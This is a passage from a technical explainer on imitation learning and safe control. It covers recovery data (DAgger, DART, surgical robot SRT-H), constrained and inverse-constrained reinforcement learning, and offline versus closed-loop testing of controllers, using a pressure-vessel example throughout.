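Recent robot studies report large gains from few rounds. In *Recova* (2026), DAgger raised a robot's average success rate from 23.8% to 77.5%, and adding separate recovery skills raised it to 87.5%. On one task, drawing a mahjong tile, people had to take over in seven of eight attempts in the first round and in none of seven in the fourth. Seven attempts are too few to show that takeovers have become rare, since a true takeover rate of one in three would still produce no takeovers in seven attempts about 6% of the time.

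In *PACER* (2026), a study of robots that take computers apart, whenever an attempt ends in an eligible failure or near miss, a person immediately takes control and demonstrates the correction from that exact state. Collecting corrections after near misses as well as failures is sensible for a plant, because near misses are more common than accidents and show the same weaknesses.

### Disturbing the expert instead

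A safer way to record recoveries is to keep the expert in charge and disturb the expert's actions. DART adds random noise to each command, and the expert has to correct the effects. The training data pair each resulting state with the action the expert intended.

The noise should resemble the mistakes that the learned controller will make. DART therefore trains a controller on the data so far, compares its actions with the demonstrator's, and sets the covariance of the next round's noise to

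$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(s,a)} \big(\hat\pi(s)-a\big)\big(\hat\pi(s)-a\big)^{\top},$$

where the sum covers $n$ recorded steps. With a single vent valve, this is simply the average squared difference between the two openings. If the controller is typically wrong by 3 percentage points, the next demonstrations get random disturbances of about that size.

DART assumes that the demonstrator is good at the task. *Disturbance-injected Robust Imitation Learning with Task Achievement* (Tahara, Sasaki and colleagues, 2022) studied what happens when the demonstrations vary in quality. The excavator had to clear an area of soil in three scoops, each ideally about one metre deep. Digging below 1.5 metres could make the machine unstable, while scoops shallower than half a metre left too much soil for later. In the simulated version, an automatic controller supplied both good and poor demonstrations.

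Ordinary DART learned to dig reliably but too shallowly because it averaged the good and poor examples. Tahara and colleagues then gave more weight to demonstrations that achieved the task better, both when training the controller and when choosing the noise. Weighting without noise was not enough, since small errors compounded and the bucket missed the right position. Combining the two performed best, but it requires a score for each demonstration, so engineers still have to define good performance.

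Tahara and colleagues consider disturbance injection safer than running a half-trained controller because only the demonstrator operates the machine.

### Waymo's test of imitation with a written reward

A simulator can produce dangerous states without endangering anyone, but the controller then needs a training signal that identifies bad outcomes. In *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), of the self-driving company Waymo, report that 30 million driving examples were not enough for a cloned controller to handle complex situations. They altered the recorded driving to create collisions and departures from the road, much as Pomerleau had shifted camera images, and added penalties for those events to the training.

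Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, went further and let the controller practise in simulation. They used more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into 6.4 million ten-second segments for training and 10,000 for testing. Their method, BC-SAC, combines behaviour cloning with a reinforcement learning algorithm called soft actor-critic (SAC). Apart from a bonus for randomness, it maximises

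$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\big[\log \pi(a\mid s)\big].$$

The first term is the reward in simulation, the second is the log-loss from cloning with its sign reversed, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Both terms guide the controller in states that the records cover, but elsewhere it relies mainly on the reward.

Because cloning supplies the normal driving style, the reward only has to describe danger:

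$$R = \min(d_{\text{car}} - 1,\, 0) + \mathrm{clip}(-1 - d_{\text{edge}},\, -2,\, 0).$$

Here $d_{\text{car}}$ is the distance in metres to the nearest other vehicle, and $d_{\text{edge}}$ is the distance beyond the road edge, which is negative while the car is on the road. The "clip" function keeps the second part between −2 and 0. A car 0.4 metres from another vehicle and well inside the road gets −0.6, so the penalty begins before a collision. Graded penalties like this worked better than a single penalty each time the car collided or left the road.

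Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on human-labelled segments to find difficult situations. It predicted whether an existing Waymo planner would have a collision or near miss if it drove the segment again. They then compared BC-SAC with plain cloning, SAC alone, and MGAIL, an adversarial method that learns from a classifier in simulation instead of a written reward. All the controllers in this table trained on the most difficult 10% of segments. The middle columns give the share of test segments with a collision or a departure from the road.

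| Method | Hardest 1% | Hardest 10% | Hardest 50% | Full test set | Distance covered, relative to the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 2.71% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.20% | 2.45% | 97% |
| SAC alone | 4.33% | 4.11% | 3.66% | 5.60% | 71% |
| BC-SAC | 2.59% | 2.01% | 1.76% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest 1%, BC-SAC failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than plain cloning. On the full test set, MGAIL had the lowest failure rate, but by a margin about as large as the variation between training runs. A written safety reward therefore helped most where the records were least useful as a guide. The full set came from a different collection of drives than the graded sets, which may be why failures there were not always rarer.

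BC-SAC also covered 12% less distance than the human drivers, so some of its safety may have come from driving more slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the distance without a major loss of safety, while a large one made the results worse.

In a sample of 40 failures from each method, MGAIL clipped other objects 16 times and left the road 8 times, compared with 8 and 2 for BC-SAC. The proposed explanation is that MGAIL's training does not explicitly penalize a slight collision in an otherwise realistic drive. BC-SAC had seven collisions after wrongly entering another lane, while MGAIL had none. BC-SAC's reward did not include anything about lanes. In 15 other BC-SAC failures, another road user hit the car. The simulator replayed the recorded movements of other traffic, so a vehicle behind could not brake if the car slowed down. Some of these collisions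 would not happen on a real road, but the simulation cannot show which.

A failure rate of 2.81% per ten-second segment is about one failure every six minutes. BC-SAC was safer than cloning in difficult situations, but far from safe enough to drive alone. Lu and colleagues propose that future work add safety as an explicit constraint.

For the vessel, engineers could write a penalty that starts at 11 bar and learn normal operation from the log. They would then not need IRL to infer the penalty from a log that contains no emergencies. They would still need a simulator that is realistic at 11 bar and above.

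### A surgical robot that learned to recover

Another option is to set up failures on purpose and record how people correct them. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *SRT-H* for a surgical robot that clips and cuts the two tubes connected to the gallbladder. The robot completed the clipping and cutting on eight pig gallbladders it had not seen before, all outside the animal's body, without a person helping to control its movements.

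*ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the training data, which two research assistants recorded after being trained by a surgical resident. The recordings cover about 20 hours of work on 34 pig gallbladders, divided into 17 small tasks. They include 13,188 normal demonstrations and 5,155 recovery demonstrations. For the recoveries, the assistants first put the instruments in a bad position, for instance by missing a grasp, and then showed how to correct it and finish the task. More than a quarter of the demonstrations therefore began in states that a careful surgeon would avoid.

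SRT-H has an upper network that chooses instructions in words and a lower network that turns them into movements. The upper network outputs the next task, a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that selects between the two. According to the project page for *SRT-H* (2025), the flag was off for normal demonstrations and on for recoveries during training. The team also used a form of DAgger to refine the upper network's instructions.

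ZME Science's *AI-Powered Surgical Robot Performed a Full Operation with Zero Help from Humans* reports an average of six self-corrections per procedure, or about 48 over the eight procedures, so recovery was clearly a normal part of the robot's work. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* adds that the upper network recognised the need for a correction with 95% accuracy but chose the right type only 70% of the time. The robot may have managed anyway because it usually had time to try again after a poor correction, which it would not have after a mistaken cut.

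Eight successes out of eight are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 31% at the 95% confidence level. People still loaded the clips and changed the tools. Hansen and colleagues excluded about 10% of the pig tissues from the data because of unusual anatomy, such as crossed tubes, so the demonstrations contain no examples of how to handle it.

A different system has since operated on live animals. In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026), a learned controller removed the appendix in three of four rabbits. In the fourth, a separate safety mechanism stopped the arm before the controller had acted on any tissue, and people finished the operation by hand.

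### Learning from failed runs

Cloning can't use a failed run directly, because copying it would teach the controller to fail. A *value function*, which estimates how well things will go after an action, can learn from successes and failures alike. Giridhar, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Imitation*, add one to a cloned robot controller and call the method Q-Planning:

1. The cloned controller proposes several short sequences of actions.
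2. The value function $Q$ scores each proposal.
3. The robot carries out an average of the proposals, with weights proportional to $e^{Q/\lambda}$.
4. After a batch of runs, the value function learns from all of them. A success earns a reward of 1 at the end and a failure earns nothing.

The cloned controller itself never changes. Giridhar and colleagues tested the method on a real two-armed robot, starting from 100 demonstrations and adding five rounds of 20 attempts per task:

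| Method | Stacking cups | Putting a card in a wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Cloned controller | 40% | 25% |
| With the value function, before practice | 65% | 40% |
| After practice, learning from all runs | 90% | 80% |
| Retraining the clone on successful runs only | 55% | 30% |

The value function helped even before practice, and learning from both successes and failures brought a further large gain. On ten long simulated tasks, ten rounds of practice raised the success rate from 93% to 99%, while retraining on successes alone levelled off at 93.5%.

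Q-Planning cannot find an action that the cloned controller would almost never propose. If the vessel's clone never opens the vent beyond 30%, scoring its proposals won't produce the 88% needed at 11.7 bar. Averaging also gives little protection against a dangerous proposal. In these experiments $\lambda$ was 1 and the values lay between 0 and 1, so the best proposal received at most about 2.7 times the weight of the worst. A person had to judge whether each real attempt succeeded, and the robot had to be allowed to fail. Dropping a cup does little harm, but the vessel's failures would have to come from a simulator.

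### What old logs cannot supply

The missing data are examples of recovery from states that good operators avoid. Having an operator relabel an old log does not supply those examples, because the log contains only states that the operator's own decisions led to. If the operator who made the log has retired, another skilled person has to provide them.

Some plant logs contain takeovers, recorded when an operator switched a control loop from automatic to manual. These rows deserve special attention because they show a person correcting a controller's mistakes. However, they show only the old controller's mistakes, and a new controller will make different ones.

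Engineers can collect recoveries from small deviations on the working vessel, with an operator ready to take over. For recoveries from 11.8 bar they need a simulator, in which operators can practise emergencies and the learned controller can fail. The log has no rows at that pressure to check the simulator against, so engineers have to base its behaviour there on physics and separate experiments, such as laboratory measurements of how fast the reaction releases heat.

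## Inferring the safety limits the expert kept to

Training a controller on simulated emergencies still requires specifying which outcomes are unacceptable. A penalty in the reward only discourages these outcomes, and a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it.

Suppose a fast batch takes the vessel past 12 bar and earns 10 points, while a slow batch stays below 12 bar and earns 9. The operator always runs the slow batch. A penalty of 1.5 points for passing 12 bar would explain this, because it would reduce the fast batch's score to 8.5. But if a new feedstock cuts the slow batch's score to 8, a controller with the same penalty switches to the fast batch. A rule against passing 12 bar explains the log equally well and would still prevent the fast batch after the change. This example follows one in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues,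 2024). The log shows only that the penalty, if there is one, exceeds 1 point. To learn more about its size, engineers would need records of operators turning down larger gains.

### The constrained decision problem

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps safety separate from the reward. It adds a cost function $c(s,a)$, which is never negative, and a threshold $b$. The task is to find

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,\pi\Big] \le b.$$

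For the vessel, $c$ could be 1 for every minute above 12 bar and 0 otherwise. The limit is *hard* if $b=0$, because the average can be zero only if the controller never lets the pressure exceed 12 bar, and *soft* if $b$ is above zero. Without discounting, a threshold of one minute per run allows one minute above 12 bar in every run, or 100 minutes in one run out of a hundred and none in the others.

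Algorithms often solve this problem by maximising $r-\lambda c$, where $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost. They raise the weight $\lambda$ when the cost is above the threshold and lower it when the cost is below. The right penalty therefore depends on the task, so a penalty inferred from one task may fail in another. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) argues that although a penalty can teach safety implicitly, transferring rewards efficiently to new tasks requires explicit constraints.

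Some soft limits cannot be replaced by a penalty. Suppose operators may push production on at most 30% of shifts, and pushing earns an extra point. The best permitted behaviour is to push on exactly 30% of shifts. Without the limit, this mixture is optimal only if pushing and not pushing earn the same reward, but then pushing on every shift is optimal too. The penalty for pushing would therefore have to be exactly 1 point for this product, and exactly 3 for another product where pushing earns 3 extra points. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves that a reward from IRL can have unsafe optimal controllers, and that two tasks with the same limit may have no penalty in common.

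### How a detour reveals a limit

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers the limit from the log. Most versions assume that engineers already know the reward, and proceed as follows:

1. Compute the best controller for the known reward, at first without any limits.
2. Look for high-reward behaviour that the controller shows and the expert never did.
3. Add a limit that rules out this behaviour but nothing in the log.
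4. Recompute the controller, and repeat until it behaves like the expert.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the maximum-entropy model to choose the limit in step 3. With a set of limits $C$, the probability of the recorded trajectories is

$$P(D\mid C)=\prod_{\zeta\in D}\frac{e^{R(\zeta)}}{Z(C)},$$

where $R(\zeta)$ is the trajectory's total reward and $Z(C)$ adds up $e^{R(\zeta)}$ over every trajectory that $C$ allows. Forbidding something the expert never did makes $Z(C)$ smaller and the recorded trajectories more probable. The best limit is therefore the one that removes the most probability without excluding any recorded trajectory.

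Taken literally, this rule would forbid everything missing from the log. Scobee and Sastry avoid this by forbidding one state, action or feature at a time, and stopping when the next one would reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the recorded and predicted behaviour by less than a set threshold.

In an invented example, a robot crosses this floor from A1 to C1. It can move up, down or right, each move loses 3 points, and it never revisits a square.

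| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | Start | Forbidden | Goal |
| Row 2 | Free | Free | Free |
| Row 3 | Free | Forbidden | Free |

The expert knows which two squares are forbidden and takes a detour through row 2 in all 20 recorded runs. The algorithm starts with only the reward and the possible moves, which allow nine routes. It gives the straight route through B1 a probability of 99.3% and the expert's route 0.2%. Forbidding B1 rules out routes with a combined probability of 99.8%, while forbidding any other square the expert avoided rules out at most 0.003%. The algorithm therefore forbids B1, which raises the probability of the expert's route to 99.3%.

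Forbidding B3 as well would remove the remaining 0.7% and reduce the divergence by about 0.007. Scobee and Sastry used a stopping threshold of 0.1 in their experiments, so the algorithm would stop before forbidding B3. The log is only weak evidence that B3 is forbidden, because even if it were allowed, 20 runs would all avoid it about 86% of the time. If someone then leaves a pallet on B2, the controller will take the only remaining route, which goes through B3.

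Scobee and Sastry found the same weakness in their test on a larger grid. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm identified several real limits but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because paths to the goal would rarely have included that move even if it were allowed. In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm located the obstacle but missed some of its squares and wrongly marked three free squares as forbidden. A lower threshold would have found more of the obstacle, at the risk of more false limits.

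### Other tasks, other experts and unknown rewards

Recording the expert on another task can reveal a hidden limit. If the robot has to go from A3 to C3 and the shortest route passes through B3, the expert's detour shows that B3 is off limits. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (2023) uses recordings of several tasks to infer one limit that applies to all of them. According to Liu and colleagues, the method needs the reward for each task and a class of plausible limits to choose from.

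Lindner and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the rewards. It describes each safe expert by feature totals, as Abbeel and Ng did, and accepts only controllers whose totals are a weighted average of the experts' totals. Suppose one operator loses 2 kg of gas per shift and spends 10% of the time above 10.5 bar, while another loses 6 kg and spends 4%. A controller that loses 4 kg and spends 7% is halfway between them, so it satisfies every limit on a weighted sum of these totals that both operators satisfy. The method would reject a controller that loses 2 kg and spends 4%, although it looks better than the halfway controller on both measures. Lindner and colleagues prove that no larger set of controllers can be guaranteed safe without further assumptions. Their guarantee covers average totals, so it does not rule out a rare disaster.

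When the reward is also unknown, many pairs of reward and limit explain the same behaviour. *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition* (2023) explains as much of the behaviour as possible with features of the task and treats the rest as a soft limit. The inferred limit therefore depends on which features the engineers assign to the task.

For continuous measurements such as pressure, an algorithm cannot test every possible state. According to Liu and colleagues, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) instead trains a neural network to estimate the probability that an action is allowed in a given state. The method multiplies these probabilities over a whole trajectory, so 1,000 steps, each with a probability of 0.99, give a score of about 0.00004. Training also penalises the network for forbidding too much, since otherwise it could forbid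 everything the expert did not do.

Liu and colleagues also describe methods for more realistic records. Soft-limit methods allow occasional violations by the expert, as long as the average cost stays below a threshold. Other methods separate experts who follow different limits, which would help if the day and night shifts had different rules. Confidence-aware methods are designed to infer a limit that is, with a chosen level of confidence, at least as strict as the real one. Engineers can also use them to tell when they have collected enough demonstrations. Researchers have tested most of these methods only in simulation.

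### Safety and reward in two recent tests

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, argue that judging whole trajectories makes a controller too cautious, because one doubtful step can make an otherwise good run count as unsafe. Their method, SafeQIL, judges individual states and does not produce an explicit safety limit. A classifier estimates how closely each state resembles those in the expert's demonstrations. In familiar states, the controller learns from the known reward. In unfamiliar states, it receives a penalty, and training holds down the estimated value of its actions, using the most similar demonstrated state as a guide. The controller can therefore learn to return to familiar states.

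The SafeQIL experiments used four simulated robot tasks, each with 40 demonstrations from a person using a keyboard. The comparison included VICRL, which estimates a probability distribution over possible limits, and soft actor-critic without any limits. The table gives the average safety cost per run, followed by the average reward. A higher cost means more or longer violations, but the average does not show what share of runs broke a limit.

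| Task | Person | No limits | VICRL | SafeQIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 0 / 11.4 | 49.2 / 27.5 | 63.0 / 21.9 | 34.2 / 5.3 |
| Circle within boundaries | 0 / 24.3 | 392.2 / 58.8 | 5.5 / 26.3 | 29.3 / 27.1 |
| Drive to buttons | 0 / 14.1 | 299.3 / 19.5 | 34.7 / −14.1 | 70.1 / −3.8 |
| Push an object | 0 / 7.5 | 245.4 / 1.5 | 55.8 / −9.1 | 57.2 / −0.6 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost by 30% to 93% compared with learning without limits, but it also lost reward on every task. VICRL, which infers explicit limits, had a lower average cost than SafeQIL on three of the four tasks, although Papadopoulos and Vouros conclude that SafeQIL consistently has lower costs than such methods. However, VICRL lost far more reward than SafeQIL on the button and pushing tasks.

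The person never broke a limit and still earned more than SafeQIL on three tasks, so at least part of the reward SafeQIL lost on those tasks was not necessary for safety. More demonstrations, even eight times as many, generally worsened the balance between safety and reward. Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's strategy drifted between recording sessions, so that the larger sets contained conflicting actions for similar states. A plant log that covers years and many operators could have the same problem.

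SafeQIL also has to practise in a simulator. Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026), in *OSIL*, avoid this by adding a different kind of record. Their method needs a large set of high-reward runs with varying levels of safety, and a small set that people have marked as undesirable. Neither set includes reward or cost labels. A neural network learns a cost that is higher in total for the undesirable runs than for the others. The controller then minimises

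$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\in D}\big[\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q_c(s_0,\pi(s_0))\big].$$

The first term is ordinary cloning on the large set. In the second, $Q_c$ is the predicted long-run cost from the start of a run. The weight $\alpha$ rises when the controller's actions have a higher predicted cost than the recorded ones.

Burnwal and colleagues tested OSIL on six simulated tasks, three with speed limits and three involving navigation. Plain cloning earned high rewards but also copied the unsafe behaviour. OSIL kept the reward high and, averaged over the tasks, outperformed the best alternative by a factor of nearly 2.8. Their cost scale sets zero at the cost of a reference controller trained with the true rewards and costs, so a controller that scores zero may still have broken a limit. OSIL starts from a constrained problem, but its final formula is again a weighted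 penalty with no threshold, so engineers cannot use it to guarantee a particular level of cost.

For the vessel, shift supervisors could mark 50 runs in which someone let the pressure rise too far. OSIL would learn to avoid similar runs, but if none of the 50 involved a failed cooling pump, it might not learn what to avoid when the pump fails. Burnwal and colleagues warn that the undesirable examples must cover all the important kinds of bad behaviour. In one navigation task, safety worsened as they reduced the number of examples from 50 to 5. In two tasks, they filled the undesirable set with a mixture of unsafe runs and runs that were merely unproductive, and none of the methods they tested learned to be safe.

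### False limits and missed limits

A false limit can be dangerous as well as inefficient. Suppose the vent never opens more than 60% in the log because the pressure never rose high enough to require more. A method that treats everything unrecorded as unsafe would forbid the 88% opening that the vessel needs at 11.7 bar. Scobee and Sastry's method would probably allow that opening, because an expert would have little reason to vent so much gas at normal pressure, even without a limit. For the same reason, it would miss a real limit at 70% that protects the pipe downstream.

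Mistakes in the assumed reward can also create false limits. If operators avoid venting at night because it is loud, but the reward has no penalty for noise, the algorithm may infer that venting at night is forbidden. The controller would then keep the vent shut even in a nighttime emergency. Logging more nights of the same behavior would only strengthen the false inference.

Conversely, a single bad shift can prevent a method from finding a real limit. Scobee and Sastry's method considers only limits that no recorded trajectory exceeds, so one excursion above 12 bar rules out a limit at 12 bar. Engineers can fix this by removing the shift from the log, but only if they already know that it broke a limit. A soft-limit method can keep the shift, but someone must then choose how much violation to allow.

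### When to write the limits down

Engineers should write down every limit that they can derive from physics, equipment ratings or regulations, because records of careful operation contain the least evidence about the most serious limits. The vessel's relief valve opens at 12 bar even if the log never shows it. Engineers also know the reason for a limit they derived, so they can tell when it should change. Scobee and Sastry describe a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of the speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine cannot. The records show only that the car never does either. On a road with a speed limit of 80 km/h, an engineer who knew why the car stayed below 100 would lower the limit, but one inferred from the records would wrongly stay at 100.

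Inference is most useful where experts follow a limit that they cannot easily state. Liu and colleagues give the example of the gap a driver leaves when merging onto a highway, which depends on speed, traffic and weather. In a plant, an algorithm might find that operators never raise the feed while the cooling flow is falling. Engineers should ask the operators why. If there is a physical reason, the engineers can record the limit and the conditions under which it applies, and if it was only a habit, they can discard it.

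Until engineers know why the expert kept to an inferred limit, they can apply it during normal operation, where a false limit mostly reduces production. They should first check in a simulator that the controller can still bring the vessel back from 11.8 bar with the limit in place. An inferred limit should never relax a written one, even if experienced operators in the log went past 12 bar without harm.

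## Testing the controller before it takes charge

A controller with sensible limits can still run the vessel badly, and engineers need to find out whether it does without putting anyone at risk. They run the safest tests first, but these show the least about what happens once the controller's own actions affect the plant.

| Test | Who is in charge | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
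| Agreement with held-out records | The operator, in the past | Gross errors, poorly learned operating modes | Drift and recovery |
| Estimate from old data | The operator, in the past | The score of a controller that acts much like the operator | Actions the operator rarely took |
| Closed-loop simulation | The controller, in a model | Compounding errors and recovery | Errors in the model |
| Search for failures | The controller, in a model | Conditions that defeat the controller | Faults that the model lacks |
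| Running alongside | The operator, live | Bad live data, disagreements with the operator | Effects of the controller's actions |
| Limited trial | The controller, with an operator ready | Real behaviour within a permitted range | Rare events |

### Agreement with held-out records

The held-out records should be whole weeks that the controller never trained on. Neighbouring one-minute rows are nearly identical, so a random selection of rows would mostly test how well the controller memorised its training data.

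Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, measured how well this kind of test predicts driving. They trained 45 networks to steer a simulated car, then compared each network's squared steering error on recorded driving with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the networks, the correlation between the two had a size of only 0.39, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Two networks had similar errors, yet one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every one, typically because it mistimed a turn or turned the wrong way. Such mistakes are large but brief, so they hardly change an average over hours of driving.

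The correlation rose to 0.54 when the test recordings included deliberate disturbances to the steering, and to 0.77 when they included images from side-facing cameras, which resemble the view from a car that has gone off course. For the vessel, engineers could score the controller on an operator's recoveries from small disturbances. They should also report its score in difficult moments separately. On real driving videos, the best network that Codevilla and colleagues examined chose the right one of four actions 83% of the time overall but only 51% in turns.

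Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025) found an even weaker link in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, which tested 82 models on longer simulated routes and also counted traffic violations. The correlations for the two error measures that had worked best for Codevilla and colleagues fell from about 0.65 to 0.22 and 0.56. Aich and colleagues got 0.69 by giving more weight to errors made when the model was uncertain. They measured uncertainty by switching off random parts of the network and checking how much its output changed.

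All 82 models were variants of one design, which probably makes the result look stronger than it would across different designs. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites work at Waymo in which open-loop error predicted closed-loop failures within a family of designs but not across families. Wang, Jiang and colleagues also compare published results for different designs and, for seven of them, report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the distance error on recorded drives and the closed-loop driving score. The figures they list give −0.14 instead, and with only seven designs, neither value is distinguishable from chance.

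A more elaborate open-loop score predicted the closed-loop score much better, with a correlation of 0.90 across eight designs. It checks each planned four-second path for collisions, departures from the road and progress. However, the closed-loop score penalises slow driving as well as crashes, and the progress component predicted it far better (0.83) than the collision component did (0.45). The design with the best collision result came fifth in closed-loop driving, which Wang and colleagues attribute to penalties for excessive caution. An open-loop measure can therefore predict the overall score well but crashes poorly. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) recommends combining at least one test on real logs with at least one closed-loop test in which other road users react.

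### Estimating performance from old data

Engineers can also try to estimate the controller's score directly from the operator's log. *Importance weighting* counts a recorded run more heavily if the new controller would have been more likely than the operator to act that way:

$$\hat J(\pi)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,G_i, \qquad w_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_E(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $G_i$ is the total reward of run $i$. To estimate the chance of a trip without an inferred reward, engineers can set $G_i$ to 1 for runs that tripped and 0 for the rest. The estimate is correct on average if the operator sometimes took each action that the controller would take, and the log contains everything that influenced both the operator's choices and the outcome.

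But very few runs count. Suppose the controller always gives one definite action, and the operator has a 99% chance of choosing the same action each minute. An eight-hour shift has 480 minutes, so the two agree throughout only 0.8% of shifts, or about nine of the 1,095 shifts in a year. All the others get a weight of zero. With 98% agreement, engineers would wait about 15 years for one usable shift. The usable shifts are also likely to be the quiet ones, since people and controllers agree most easily when nothing is happening.

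Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) met this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, when they used hospital records to evaluate a learned treatment policy for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of only 25 had received exactly the treatment that the policy recommended, and their stays in intensive care were much shorter than usual. According to one estimator, the best policy was never to treat anyone, because the patients whom doctors had left untreated were less ill. A controller that never opens the vessel's vent could look excellent for the same reason.

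Newer and larger datasets have not solved this. The *effective sample size*, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, is roughly the number of equally weighted runs that would give as much information. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) used 500 test patients, but the effective sample size was between 1 and 2 for every policy except the clinicians' own. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) had 44,894 stroke patients and an effective sample size of about 94, although its model included only two treatment decisions per patient.

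The size of each difference between the two policies affects the error, as does the number of decisions. *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which ten decisions with a large difference produced bigger errors than a hundred with a small one, even though the largest possible weight was the same. Old data are therefore most useful for judging small changes to what the operators already do. Gottesman and colleagues advise researchers to always examine the weights and to prefer policies close to current practice.

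*Fitted Q-evaluation* doesn't use these weights. It trains a model on the log to predict the long-run reward of following the new controller, but the model has to extrapolate wherever the operator never took the controller's action. It can also confuse an action's effect with the reason the operator took it. In Rhee's evaluation, a learned stroke treatment policy at first appeared to outperform the physicians by 0.0101 on the study's scale (p = 0.0002). But sicker patients had received more intensive treatment and then done worse, and the reward partly measured how ill they were on arrival. After Rhee subtracted the outcome expected from each patient's initial condition, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance. The correction may also have removed about a quarter of any real benefit, but that is too little to explain the drop.

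The vessel's log could lead to the same mistake. Operators open the vent widest during the worst upsets, so wide openings tend to precede trips, and a careless evaluator might conclude that venting causes the trips.

### Bounding the loss over plausible rewards

Estimating a score under one inferred reward leaves out the uncertainty about the reward itself. Brown and Niekum include it by calculating how bad the controller could be under many rewards that fit the log:

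1. Use Bayesian IRL to draw a large number of plausible rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$.
2. For each one, compute the best possible controller's score and subtract the score of the controller under test: $Z_i = \max_{\pi'} J_{R_i}(\pi') - J_{R_i}(\pi)$.
3. Sort the losses $Z_i$ from smallest to largest.
4. Report the loss at a chosen level, such as 95%, moved up slightly to allow for the limited number of draws.

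With 1,000 draws, the 95% level would be the 950th smallest loss. Brown and Niekum's formula uses the 961st instead, which gives 95% confidence that the reported loss is at least the true 95% level. The formula assumes independent draws, but their sampling method produces each reward by slightly changing the previous one, so 1,000 draws may give only as much information as a smaller number of independent draws.

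The bound compares the tested controller with the best possible one for each reward, because the operator may make mistakes. No operator can do better than the best possible controller, so the bound also limits how far the tested controller falls short of the operator.

In small grid worlds, the 95% bound held in 98% of tests. An older formula would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to guarantee what this method achieved with one. In the earlier driving example, the bounds were 0.85 for the careful driver, 1.09 for the careless one and 2.44 for the aggressive one. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same bound to choose which demonstrations to request next, which is useful when the first bound is too high.

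The bound on loss can be far too low if its assumptions are wrong. Brown and Niekum tested demonstrators who acted at random a fifth of the time, and the method often underestimated the loss when it was configured for nearly perfect experts. Missing features are more dangerous, as they are for feature matching. If no feature records the relief valve opening, a controller that opens it every day can get a very low bound, and more draws or demonstrations would not reveal the mistake.

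Even with the right features, a bound at the 95% level excludes the least favourable 5% of rewards. If 97% of the draws give a loss of 0.1 and the other 3% a loss of 50, the reported figure is 0.1. As with BROIL, if the log contains no trips, the share of these high-loss rewards depends mostly on the engineer's prior. The bound is therefore more useful for comparing controllers than for showing that one is safe.

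### Simulation and the search for failures

*Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and recovery among the things open-loop tests cannot measure. A simulator can test all of them, because the controller's actions determine its next inputs.

For the vessel, engineers should start simulated runs at 10.3, 11 and 11.8 bar as well as at normal pressure. The simulator should include the same measurement delays, sticking valves and lower-level controllers as the real plant. Engineers can check it by feeding it recorded valve commands and comparing its pressures with those in the log. Because the amount of fouling on the cooling coil isn't known exactly, they can repeat the tests with different amounts to see how much the results change. Experienced operators should face the same simulated upsets so that their trip rate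 can be compared with the controller's. A controller that trips in 2% of the upsets is an improvement if the operators trip in 10%, but not if they trip in none.

No single closed-loop measure is enough. In Codevilla and colleagues' simulations, the distance a car covered towards its goal correlated at only 0.44 with the distance it drove between traffic violations. A vessel test should therefore report trips, time at high pressure and lost gas separately.

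Ordinary simulated shifts rarely contain anything dangerous, so engineers also need to search for failures deliberately. In *adaptive stress testing*, a search program chooses disturbances minute by minute, such as a warmer feed, a drifting sensor or a slow valve. It gains points for causing a trip and loses them for choosing improbable disturbances, so it tends to find the most likely ways for the controller to fail. If engineers retrain the controller on these failures, they need new cases for the next test.

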